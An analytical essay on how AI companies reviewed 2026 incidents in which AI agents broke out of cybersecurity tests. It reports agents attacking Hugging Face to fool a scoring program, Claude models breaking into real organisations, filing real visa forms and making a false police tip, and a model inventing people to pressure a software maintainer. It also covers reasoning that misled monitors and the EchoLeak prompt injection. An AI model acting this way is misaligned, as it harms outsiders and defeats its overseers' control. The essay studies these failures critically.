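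Within its technical scope, the report covers much more than the immediate fault. The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of these (22%), but those unsolved tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were also more likely to join the board the longer they worked. OpenAI's accompanying post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), adds that the company had not extended the safeguards in its public products to all of its internal tests. Its monitors, which read the reasoning that models write out as they work, were not running on these tests either.

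These are what Reason calls latent conditions. But OpenAI doesn't explain why it had concentrated its monitoring on coding work, or who approved the restart on 7 July. It also attributes the incident to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is hard to reconcile with its own timeline. Agents had been leaving files on the shared service since April, and had reached the internet without permission in both May and June.

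The report and the post also differ by one important word. OpenAI wrote in the report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", and in the post that they "should have".

Legal risk may have made OpenAI cautious about saying who decided what, though there is no evidence that lawyers changed the report's text. The company hired the security firm CrowdStrike and other experts to assist its outside lawyers. CyberScoop reported that 15 state attorneys general had written to demand more details, and that Alabama's attorney general had issued a subpoena in the week the report came out.

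Journalists wanted more technical detail too. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, pointed out that OpenAI had left out the instructions it gave the agents, and found its report less technical than Hugging Face's July report, which included code and evidence from its systems.

### The 34 measures in the action plan

OpenAI's plan lists 34 numbered measures, and one of them, a tool for halting tests, appears twice. The table sorts the measures by level and action strength. Some ratings are debatable because they are based on short descriptions.

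| Part of the plan | Measures | Level | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research infrastructure | 14 | Equipment and staff | 6 strong (isolating the tests), 8 intermediate (security testing, alerts, a shutdown tool) |
| Monitoring of models' reasoning | 3 | Equipment and staff | 3 intermediate |
| Training and evaluation | 13 | 12 equipment and staff, 1 local management | 9 change the models' training and are hard to rate, 3 intermediate, 1 weak |
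| Incident response | 4 | Company | 4 weak |

Isolation is a strong measure for the same reason as hospital tubing that fits only one socket. Measures that change the models' training don't fit the hospital scale, because training a model changes the machine itself, unlike training staff, who can forget what they learned. But the result is harder to check than a socket, and in this case training had reinforced the bad behaviour.

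Of the 34 measures, 15 are strong if those nine are counted as strong, and six (18%) if they are counted as weak. Even the lower share is more than twice that in either of the Australian hospital studies. The comparison makes OpenAI look somewhat better than it should, because a software company can redesign its own systems more easily than a hospital can. Much of the work was also unfinished. OpenAI lists several tools that it "is developing" under the heading "Changes made".

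The plan addresses a much narrower range of levels. Twenty-nine of the 34 measures concern the equipment and the staff who operate it, and none requires action from a regulator or government. The measures also don't include help for other companies' defences. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, had asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing resources for that purpose, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*.

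None of the measures changes the incentives of staff or managers, although several change what OpenAI rewards its models for. None adds staff or sets a slower schedule for training or releases. Two could slow the work in an emergency. One sets thresholds for intervening in a training run, and the other is a rule on when staff should pause an activity after an alert.

The plan also includes no review of the decision to run such tests with safeguards switched off. OpenAI can reasonably argue that it needs to know the most a model can do before deciding how to protect the public. A company that never ran such tests might release a dangerous model without realising it.

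But OpenAI could have made the tests safer without abandoning them. It could have dropped the tasks that no model had solved, though it then wouldn't have learned whether a new model could solve them. It could also have limited how long the agents worked. After the incident, it found that using ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software could make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during the ExploitGym tests. The numbered measures don't require this setup in future tests, although OpenAI mentions controls on instructions among its conditions for bringing models back into use.

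The last measure is the most structural. It will clarify who may pause an activity, isolate systems or approve a restart. It ranks as weak because it exists only on paper, but it changes authority and addresses the decisions made on 27 June and 7 July. The pause rule matters for the same reason. After the most severe alerts, staff should now pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, they let the run continue even after confirming that something unexpected was happening.

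OpenAI also says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but OpenAI improved them with hindsight, so this incident is easier to catch than the next one. An alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and the one on 27 June did reach the right people.

### Changes outside the plan

The responses that most disrupted OpenAI's work are not among the 34 measures. On 25 July OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model behind most of the attack, and of models derived from it. It had already blocked ExploitGym from running. It also moved staff to security, safety and alignment work, and paused reinforcement learning (the stage of training that rewards models for successful behaviour) on its latest models intended for release.

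In late August OpenAI was restarting some work under new controls, but it was holding its largest planned training run of this kind until it had more evidence that its models would behave as intended. The company said it was using much more computing power for monitoring, and that the changes had brought "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI was also delaying its next model, Astra.

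OpenAI changed its pace, staffing and resources, starting before the review was finished. This counts against the simplest version of the power theories, in which companies protect their plans and settle for reminders. But the changes were emergency measures, like the CDC's temporary closure of its laboratories in 2014. OpenAI also committed to "pacing capabilities when needed", but the action plan contains no rule for deciding when to delay a release.

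### The METR and Redwood inquiry

OpenAI also let outsiders see far more than companies usually do. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes six days of work at OpenAI's offices over three visits. The three investigators questioned nine OpenAI researchers in some depth and received about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions, including their written reasoning. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI for their analysis.

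The two sides agreed on these terms:

- **Questions.** There were seven. Six covered which models took part, their instructions, actions, reasoning and collaboration, and whether they had concealed anything. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test itself had contributed.
- **Dates.** OpenAI chose 26 June to 13 July. Nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.
- **Access.** The investigators could not run the main model. OpenAI said that its own researchers could not use it either.
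- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information, and it allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning.
- **Exclusions.** The investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned remedies.

The inquiry added to OpenAI's account, finding that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report describes agents trying to steal solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents could already produce the answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the program that would score them. The agents referred in their reasoning to a check on how they had obtained each answer, but OpenAI's version of the test had no such check.

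That difference affects the choice of remedy. Hiding the answers better would not have stopped agents that already had them, but teaching models to report that a task is impossible, and to stop, might have. OpenAI's post describes both the agents' preoccupation with the scoring and new training that rewards them for stopping safely.

The terms kept the inquiry away from the company's decisions. On-call staff let the run continue on 27 June, which was within the agreed dates, but none of the seven questions covered how staff responded. The team's sighting in late May was before those dates. In September, Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that agents had hijacked Hugging Face accounts and probed the site in May, and some of that activity was also too early to be covered. OpenAI had mentioned in its report that agents used Hugging Face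 accounts that month, but said there was no evidence of a link to the July incident.

The terms were restrictive in much the same way as the Baker Panel's charter. They also left out three topics that METR had listed in a general framework for such investigations, including how the behaviour had arisen in training.

Wijk and colleagues acknowledge two further weaknesses. They had too much material to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although agents running that model had taken part in the attack. The model made several errors that they were slow to notice, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. METR also depends on good relations with AI companies. Wijk and colleagues worried that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. Kletz's investigators faced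 a similar pressure because they worried about promotion.

The investigators nonetheless stand by their conclusions, and state that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions beyond the redactions the report notes. One of these concerns how the company trained and used the main model. OpenAI brought the investigators in while its own investigation was still under way, its staff answered their questions, and it twice invited them back after they pointed out gaps in the data. They call this "an excellent precedent" for independent investigation. That description fits the inquiry as an account of what the agents did, but the inquiry can't serve as an independent check on how OpenAI managed the tests.

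### Warnings, deadlines and a resignation

A month after the two reports, journalists described a possible cause that OpenAI's technical report does not mention. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) quotes a New York Times article of 29 September about two employees who emailed top executives months before the attack because they were worried that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to move as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the company added no security protocols, according to the employees.

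The Times had seen messages containing the warnings, so there is fairly good evidence that they were given. The claim that nothing changed comes from employees who spoke anonymously, but the complaint matches OpenAI's later finding that its monitors were not running on the tests that led to the attack. If the employees are right about the executives' reply, the release schedule was a structural cause of the incident.

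Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, concludes that OpenAI should replace its management. That might be fair, but new managers working to the same release dates could easily make the same choice.

Other evidence also suggests that OpenAI's safety staff were under pressure. aidatumpoint's newsletter article *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* quotes a memo by Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer. Chen wrote that demands on safety were increasing because "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and releasing them sooner. The memo announced a reorganisation that put the safety teams under a vice-president who reports to Chen. As at Pirbright, the people checking the work now answered to someone who also needed it to go ahead. However, working closely with researchers may help the safety teams spot problems early.

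Several senior people also left, including the heads of safety systems and ethics, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). Their departures don't show that the teams were too small, and OpenAI moved other staff into safety work after the attack.

The most detailed criticism from a named insider came from David Robinson, who said he had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports. He resigned after three and a half years and explained why in The Atlantic on 3 October. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thought the company rushed from launch to launch without taking enough care. His main argument, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026), was that OpenAI's approach of looking for problems and then improving its protections "by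 its very nature, guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the systems become more capable.

Robinson's complaint that the "culture is broken" points to no particular remedy, much like Kurokawa's explanation of Fukushima. Robinson's argument about trial and error is more useful, though it doesn't fit the Hugging Face incident perfectly because the main model was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Still, OpenAI treated containment largely as a matter of trial and error in early July, when it repaired the faults it had found and restarted the tests.

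Robinson's alternative is a safety standard like the nuclear industry's, according to Newsradio 600 KOGO's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). A company would struggle to meet it when its agents can exploit weaknesses nobody knew about. Robinson's supporters could reply that this is a reason to wait. The disagreement is largely about whether the failures will stay small enough to learn from.

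OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices. The reply is consistent with its pause in training and delay of Astra, but doesn't address the criticism that launch dates leave too little time for care.

The separate review of OpenAI's processes could show whether release dates influenced the decisions of 27 June and 7 July. As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published any results from that review, so outsiders can't tell. OpenAI never clearly promised to publish them, saying only that the work would "inform additional improvements".

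## Other incident reviews by AI companies and evaluators

OpenAI has published an account of its own decisions before. On 25 April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and endorsing bad ideas, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days after the update.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI gave a technical cause and a managerial one. It had started rewarding the model for thumbs-up ratings from users, which probably weakened the rewards that had limited flattery. Before the launch, some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard tests and a trial with a small group of users looked good, and managers went ahead. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy.

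OpenAI promised to add such tests, let volunteers try new versions early, and treat bad behaviour as a reason to block a launch. All three are procedural fixes, though the last also reaches the company level because it changes what can stop a release. None of them removes the commercial reason to value users' approval: people return to a product they like.

OpenAI reported less sycophancy in its next major model, GPT-5. When it withdrew GPT-4o that August, many users complained, and it soon restored the model for paying customers. In lawsuits filed in November 2025, families alleged that GPT-4o had continued to encourage vulnerable users after OpenAI had rolled back the April update. If the employees who warned about monitoring in 2026 are right, the managerial failure also recurred, with executives again putting a launch ahead of the doubts of people close to the work.

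### Grok's two explanations

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt that gives Grok its standing instructions. The company promised to publish its prompts, prevent staff from changing them without review, and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

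Two months later Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. This time xAI blamed outdated code that had been active for 16 hours and had made Grok echo users' extremist posts. The code included an instruction not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. xAI deleted the code and published a new prompt.

Both explanations may be accurate, but they cover only the immediate causes. Musk had wanted a chatbot less constrained than its rivals, and shortly before the July episode xAI had told Grok in its published prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI deleted that instruction after the episode but did not examine the product decision behind it in its explanation. In November 2025 Grok wrote in French that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were for disinfection, and French prosecutors opened an inquiry. The three episodes had different triggers, as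 one would expect from Rasmussen's argument, though nobody outside xAI can show that they had the same cause.

### How Anthropic changed its explanation

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes three cases in which its model Claude reached the internet during a test and broke into a real organisation's systems.

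Each test was a "capture-the-flag" exercise, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but the connection was open because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the tests.

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional one, and reached a database containing several hundred rows of its data.
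- Claude Mythos 5 published a booby-trapped package on PyPI, the public library of Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it, and Claude used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's infrastructure.
- A research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

Anthropic's staff wrote the report within a week of starting their search. They judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software that runs a test. Their remedies were to secure the tests, monitor them more closely and check outside suppliers more rigorously.

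On 9 September Anthropic published a second assessment and withdrew part of the first. In July its staff had relied on Claude's written reasoning, in which Claude kept describing the internet as a simulation. They had since edited the evidence shown to Mythos 5 and re-run it from chosen points in the record. Clearer signs that the targets were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm, but did not much change what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributed the incidents partly to two kinds of misalignment: reasoning biased towards whatever let the task continue, and recklessness in pursuing the task.

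In July Anthropic had expressed "cautious optimism", partly because the research model had decided to stop. But when its staff re-ran that model from the same point, it backed off only about 5.5% of the time. The written reasoning had misled software as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, and about 50% when it could not.

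### From the model's behaviour to the company's choices

An explanation that blames the model rather than a faulty setting is not necessarily more structural. If investigators stopped at "recklessness", it could become the AI equivalent of the "poor human performance" that the NTSB's chairman saw at Lexington. Anthropic's staff went on to ask how training had produced the behaviour. They found no definitive root cause but described two conditions that probably contributed.

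One was the pace of work. Models like Claude learn partly by attempting many practice tasks, some of which are broken or reward cheating. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring the company was producing these tasks faster than its systems could check them. It froze changes to the tasks for about a month in April and found problems in more than 10% of them. Even after that, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms.

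The other was a choice between two versions of Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained one with tasks that taught it to accept failure when it met a legitimate obstacle, and the other without them. Staff found the second much more usable, so Anthropic released it. The choice was easier to defend at the time, because the company's safety tests showed only a small difference, within the normal variation between training runs. In September Anthropic said that removing the tasks was a mistake and had probably made Mythos 5 unusually misaligned. In a later experiment, a version trained on more such tasks scored 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5.

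Anthropic named this structural cause in its own review, whereas BP's team at Texas City never traced the accident back to a decision made in London. Anthropic's admission counts against the idea that companies always protect decisions made by senior management, although Birkland's warning about self-serving lessons applies. Anthropic presents itself as a company that takes safety seriously, and a finding that the industry needs more alignment research suits it better than a finding about budget cuts would have suited BP.

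Several of the remedies in the August post are strong. Cybersecurity tests now run without internet access by default, and a new monitor blocks escape attempts before they take effect. Anthropic also paused some tests and its riskier training for several weeks. One of the weaker measures is to word limits as instructions to the model ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions of the test, because this depends on the model complying.

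Anthropic's only remedy for the usability decision is a promise that it "won't accept this sort of compromise" as it trains more powerful models. It does not say who could refuse such a compromise or on what evidence. On pace, it wants governments and companies to agree on a verifiable way to slow development together. That remedy would be at the top of Rasmussen's levels, but it depends on others. Anthropic did not commit to a slower release schedule of its own.

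### The contractor in all four cases

The September assessment added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. Anthropic's first search had missed it, but staff came across the records in August while gathering material for METR. The prospect of outside scrutiny had therefore already improved the company's own review. A much larger search of about 481 million records found nothing else as serious.

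The same contractor, Irregular, had built all four tests. Its *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains one of them. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name, and their usual background check missed a little-known real website that used it. Irregular points out that the instructions gave the model the internal addresses where it should look for its target, and that most runs stayed inside the simulation. Anthropic emphasises that the instructions set no limits on where the model could search. Both may be true, since the instructions could give those addresses without forbidding the model from searching elsewhere.

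A shared contractor is a structural condition, because one firm's habits affect every test it builds. Anthropic said in July that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". Its new rules require every outside organisation that tests its least protected models to check for open connections first. But Anthropic did not explain how the misunderstanding arose, or why neither company had checked the connection between January and July. To answer those questions, which concern contracts and supervision, it would need to examine its own conduct as a customer.

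### What METR obtained

Anthropic and METR have signed an agreement for an independent investigation of the four incidents. METR may see records from outside the period of the incidents and may interview employees, who are free to share confidential information. These terms are broader than those of the Hugging Face inquiry, which did not cover earlier incidents from training, according to METR (2026). The agreement runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can extend it. Counted from the announcement, the eight weeks would have ended in early November, but METR does not appear to have published any results by early December.

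Access does not guarantee that METR can publish what it learns. Anthropic's summary of the agreement doesn't mention who may remove material from the report, and the limits on publication differed widely between two other METR projects at the company. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic could have vetoed their review but removed nothing. They had seen only the risk report itself. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), researchers with much better access could share their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. That concern is reasonable for research methods, but less so for details such as who approved a test.

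### Visa forms and a false police tip

The next disclosure, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026), describes cases outside hacking contests in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website, ran commands on a server through a basic software flaw, or got around limits on access to data. Anthropic staff considered these cases much less serious than the break-ins, with minimal effects.

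Anthropic left out the names of the organisations, partly at their request, but journalists identified some of them. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one visa application reached the US State Department's website in May and 19 more in August, and that officials had processed none of them when the mistake came to light. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports another case, in which Claude Haiku 4.5 told a police department that it recalled seeing someone who matched a description in a homicide case.

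The agent filed the visa forms after practice websites failed to load, according to *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026). A missing target also preceded several earlier incidents. Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated company before it found the real one, the research model could not reach its target at all, and OpenAI's agents were working on tasks that were probably impossible. Anthropic recognised the danger in August, when it asked outside testers to confirm that every cybersecurity task could be solved. The 19 visa applications were filed that same month, during a different kind of task.

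*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. This is a strong fix at the lowest level. It covers many tasks at once, including those with flaws nobody has noticed, and it doesn't require anyone to explain why so many practice tasks were broken. But it can't protect the public when customers use Claude on the live web, which many of them pay to do.

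### When the evaluators caused the incident

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident of its own between 25 and 28 July. In 122 attempts at two cybersecurity challenges, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, according to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes. Mythos 5 took 17 of them. In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI knows of no resulting harm.

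The test was configured as intended. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests models with open internet access and some safety filters off to find out what a criminal could do with them. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes AISI's acknowledgement that these choices partly enabled the behaviour. The incident weakened Anthropic's July explanation within days of its publication, because the same model had attacked outsiders in a test where the internet connection was intentional.

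AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses on 23 October. AISI (2026) examined how the model's misalignment had contributed to the incident, and reported that it had improved the isolation and monitoring of its tests. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI no longer gives models internet access by default. This changed how AISI runs the hazardous activity, a kind of change that reviewers of ordinary accidents seldom recommend. AISI could also make the change itself, for little money, and keep the testing programme in place.

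Epoch AI is a research group that tracks AI progress. Its *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* describes three events in October, during an alignment evaluation involving the company Trajectory Labs, in which agents probed Epoch's site for weaknesses and impersonated its staff. They reached no private data. Reports from victims are rare in this field, and useful because victims have little reason to play down what happened. But Epoch could see only the traffic to its website, and depended on Trajectory to learn the cause.

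In its own November report, Trajectory identified a gap in oversight while a manager was on leave. This cause lies in local management, one step above the agents and the people running them. A handover checklist is the obvious procedural fix, but finding the structural causes would mean asking why one person's absence could leave the agents without a supervisor, and whether the company had enough staff or a rule that stopped tests when nobody was in charge.

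### Incidents without a public review

Other companies have confirmed similar incidents. CNN reported in August 2026 that a Meta model had broken into another company during testing, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies. Neither Meta nor Google appears to have published a review as detailed as Anthropic's, so outsiders can't compare causes or remedies.

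Before the public can study an incident, someone must notice it, which the two victims that Anthropic first managed to contact had not done. The company then decides whether to disclose it and how much to tell. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”*, describes OpenAI agents that took over an old German-language wiki and used it as a message board, and writes that OpenAI seems to have known for months before the case became public.

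Outsiders report some of what companies leave out. Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, a collection of reports on agents' activity on the public internet, includes an October post on models from MiniMax, GLM and Grok that tried to get past a US government website's registration and bot checks. In another case, the volunteers who found the activity could not tell which model was responsible or who was running it. Without access to a company's records, outsiders can describe what an agent did but not who set the task or ignored a warning.

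This selection makes it unfair to rank companies by their published incidents. Suppose two companies each have 20 incidents a year. One searches its records thoroughly and publishes 12, while the other barely looks and publishes one. The careful company will appear 12 times as dangerous. Anthropic has the most entries in the table below largely because it searched its records and published what it found.

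The published reviews probably also look better than the full set would, since a company has more reason to keep an embarrassing explanation private. In its published reviews, Anthropic went furthest in naming causes within the company. But nearly all the strong remedies in the reviews covered here changed the tests or the models, and the measures aimed at the company itself were mostly rules and promises.

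| Review | Main causes named | Main remedies | Highest level the remedies reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, May 2025 (sycophancy) | Rewards based on users' ratings; managers launched despite testers' doubts | New tests; bad behaviour can block a launch | Company |
| xAI, May 2025 | Unauthorised change to the prompt | Published prompts, review of changes, constant monitoring | Local management |
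| xAI, July 2025 | Outdated code and instructions | Deleted the code; new prompt | Equipment and staff |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Open internet connection; too little monitoring | More secure tests; stricter checks on suppliers | Company |
| Anthropic, August and September 2026 | Biased reasoning and recklessness; flawed practice tasks; usability put before safety training | Isolation, blocking monitors, rules for outside testers, more safety training | Company |
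| Anthropic, October 2026 | Models worked around limits and acted on real websites | No live web access in internal evaluations | Equipment and staff |
| AISI, August and October 2026 | Deliberately open tests; misaligned model | Internet access no longer standard; better isolation and monitoring | The institute's testing policy, equivalent to company level |

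## How AI companies could change their own reviews

An AI company can examine its own decisions without a new law, because it already chooses who reviews an incident, what the reviewers may ask and who checks on the remedies afterwards. Each of the seven changes below addresses a point where earlier reviews, in AI or elsewhere, missed or dropped a structural cause.

| Change | What it is meant to prevent |
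|---|---|
| Start the timeline at the first warning that nobody acted on | Reviewers start at the damage and miss earlier decisions |
| Require a finding at every level, or a stated reason for having none | Investigators stop at the first familiar error they know how to fix |
| Rate every remedy by action strength | In a long list, a reminder looks as substantial as a redesign |
| Have somebody outside the programme set the scope | Managers leave their own decisions out of the review |
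| Give each remedy an owner and a date | Work lapses because nobody is responsible for it, as after Exercise Alice |
| Check later for similar incidents | Managers treat a finished document as a solved problem |
| Analyse incidents together | Each review covers one event, so a lasting condition goes unnoticed |

### Putting the changes into practice

OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face attack ends with a table of key technical events. The table begins on 20 April, well before the attack, and includes the repairs of early July. But it omits the alert of 27 June and the restart of the tests on 7 July. OpenAI describes both elsewhere in the report, and neither is strictly a technical event. A timeline of warnings and decisions would show both prominently. To guard against hindsight, it should also list similar alerts from the same weeks that turned out to be harmless, so that readers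 can judge how much the important one stood out.

Requiring a finding at every level would help prevent omissions like the one described in *V&V takes on OpenAI's long-horizon incidents*, an essay by a specialist in checking systems against their requirements. The essay discusses a different OpenAI report, about a model that acted without the user's permission. OpenAI's published rules for its models, the Model Spec, already required the model to ask first. The report never mentioned that rule, so readers couldn't learn why OpenAI's tests had missed the breach. Reviewers also need to be able to say that they have no finding at a level, and why, so that they don't invent one.

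Rating remedies is harder for AI than for hospitals. *OpenAI offers straight-laced postmortem*, a commentary on the Hugging Face report, objects that OpenAI describes monitoring as a way of reducing misalignment when monitoring only deals with the symptoms. A company could avoid this confusion by stating whether each remedy removes the unwanted behaviour, blocks its effects or only detects it.

OpenAI's board already has a Safety and Security Committee that could set a review's scope from outside the research programme. According to OpenAI's own description, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), an internal advisory group recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders approve or reject the advice, and the committee oversees their decisions. OpenAI told Fortune that the committee was overseeing the Hugging Face review. The committee could go further by writing the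 terms of reference itself and seeing the draft before managers do. This would reduce the conflict of interest but not remove it, because the committee's members would still depend on managers for information and may have approved the strategy under review.

In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) suggest that, before any incident occurs, companies record each safety objection, answer it in writing and pass it to somebody outside the chain of managers who are under pressure to launch. If OpenAI had handled its employees' emails about monitoring this way, reviewers would have the executives' reasons on file. Barkett and colleagues also warn that an organisation can complete every safety process and still drift towards disaster, because the drift happens through people following the rules. Staff can fill in a new review form mechanically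 too. The warning rests on Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX, which all ended badly, and Barkett and colleagues accept that such cases can't show how often drift ends badly.

When incidents are rare, it takes a long time to tell whether a remedy has stopped them from recurring. Suppose agents break out of a company's tests four times a year on average, at random. Even if a remedy did nothing, there would be about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of three months without a breakout and about a 2% chance (e⁻⁴) of a whole year without one. Three months without a breakout would therefore be weak evidence that the remedy worked. The company could learn faster by counting blocked attempts, which are more common, and by replaying the old incident with new models. A replay tests only the models and the barriers around them, so the company could also hold an unannounced drill to test whether staff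 would now stop the run.

### Blameless postmortems

Many software companies already use blameless postmortems, in which reviewers encourage staff to speak openly by agreeing not to blame or punish anyone for an honest mistake. John Allspaw, who ran technical operations at the online marketplace Etsy, popularised the practice in 2012, drawing on Sidney Dekker's work on human error. The engineer who typed the wrong command knows best what was on the screen and why the command seemed safe. If engineers expect to lose their jobs, they will reveal as little as possible, and the company may then fix the wrong thing.

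The method suits failures like the ChatGPT outage of June 2025. OpenAI traced it to a routine daily update of the operating system, which restarted a network service and disconnected the affected machines. Blaming whoever set up the update would have taught the company little. A reviewer could usefully ask why machines in live use were updating themselves at all.

The objection to blameless reviews is that they can also spare management. The team's postmortem may never mention its managers' decisions about deadlines and staffing. The executive who set the deadline then doesn't have to explain that decision, even though the engineer has to explain a mistake in detail, however kindly the reviewers ask.

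Reviewers can avoid this by treating decisions at every level alike, naming the role instead of the person and asking why the decision seemed sensible at the time. In the solvent example, "head office moved the store to free up space" identifies a structural cause without blaming anyone. Naming only the role works less well near the top, because everyone knows who the chief executive is. A promise not to punish shouldn't cover people who hide evidence or knowingly take reckless risks.

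### Records of what the agent did

A postmortem on an AI agent also has to explain the agent's behaviour. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) divides the possible causes into three groups and lists the records an investigator needs to test each. The examples in the table come from the Hugging Face incident, which happened after the paper was written.

| Group | What it covers | Example | Most useful records |
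|---|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data, training methods, standing instructions and the software around the model | Training sometimes rewarded agents for probing systems that were off limits | Logs of changes to the system, training documents, standing instructions |
| Contextual factors | The task, the tools and the information available | Some tasks were probably impossible, and a shared service let agents leave messages | Users' prompts, material the agent read, tool permissions and errors |
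| Cognitive errors | Mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting | Agents wrongly believed that the scoring program checked how they had found an answer | The agent's written reasoning, answers and actions |

Ezell and colleagues use "cognitive errors" to mean visible flaws in what an agent does, without assuming that it thinks like a person. The agent's reasoning and actions can help with all three groups, but Ezell and colleagues warn that written reasoning may not match what drives a model. Anthropic went wrong this way in July.

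They use EchoLeak, a weakness researchers found in Microsoft's Copilot assistant in 2025, to show why the records matter. An email containing hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private data. Microsoft fixed the weakness, but without the logs outsiders can't tell whether Copilot misclassified the instructions as a genuine request or identified them as malicious and followed them anyway. These failures need different remedies.

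Companies need to keep such records long enough to investigate incidents they recognise late. In 2025 Anthropic stored customers' inputs and outputs for 30 days by default. OpenAI's staff noticed the unauthorised activity in late May but connected their tests to the Hugging Face attack only on 20 July, nearly eight weeks later. A company that applied a 30-day limit to its internal tests would have deleted its records of the first warning by then. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on finding out why a model misbehaved, recommends saving at least the full transcript and a copy of the agent's files so that investigators can replay the event. It acknowledges that such work is laborious, and practical only if a company's monitors raise few false alarms.

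### Records of who decided

Ezell and colleagues' framework barely covers organisational causes. They borrow from a four-level aviation scheme whose top two levels are organisational influences and, below that, poor supervision. Their own list of factors omits both levels and has no entry for budgets, staffing, schedules or authority. It does include design and development choices, so an investigator could start from a badly designed reward and ask who approved it. But a change log usually doesn't record who wanted a change or what they gave up for it. Ezell and colleagues say their list is incomplete, and a company could add the two missing levels.

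*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists some of the records this would require: approval and escalation procedures, oversight structures, the risks the company had assumed, and changes to its safeguards. The paper's reporting template lets a reporter tick "organisational context" or "governance or policy gaps" as a suspected cause. Including these options helps, but the template doesn't require anyone to explain why a box is left unticked.

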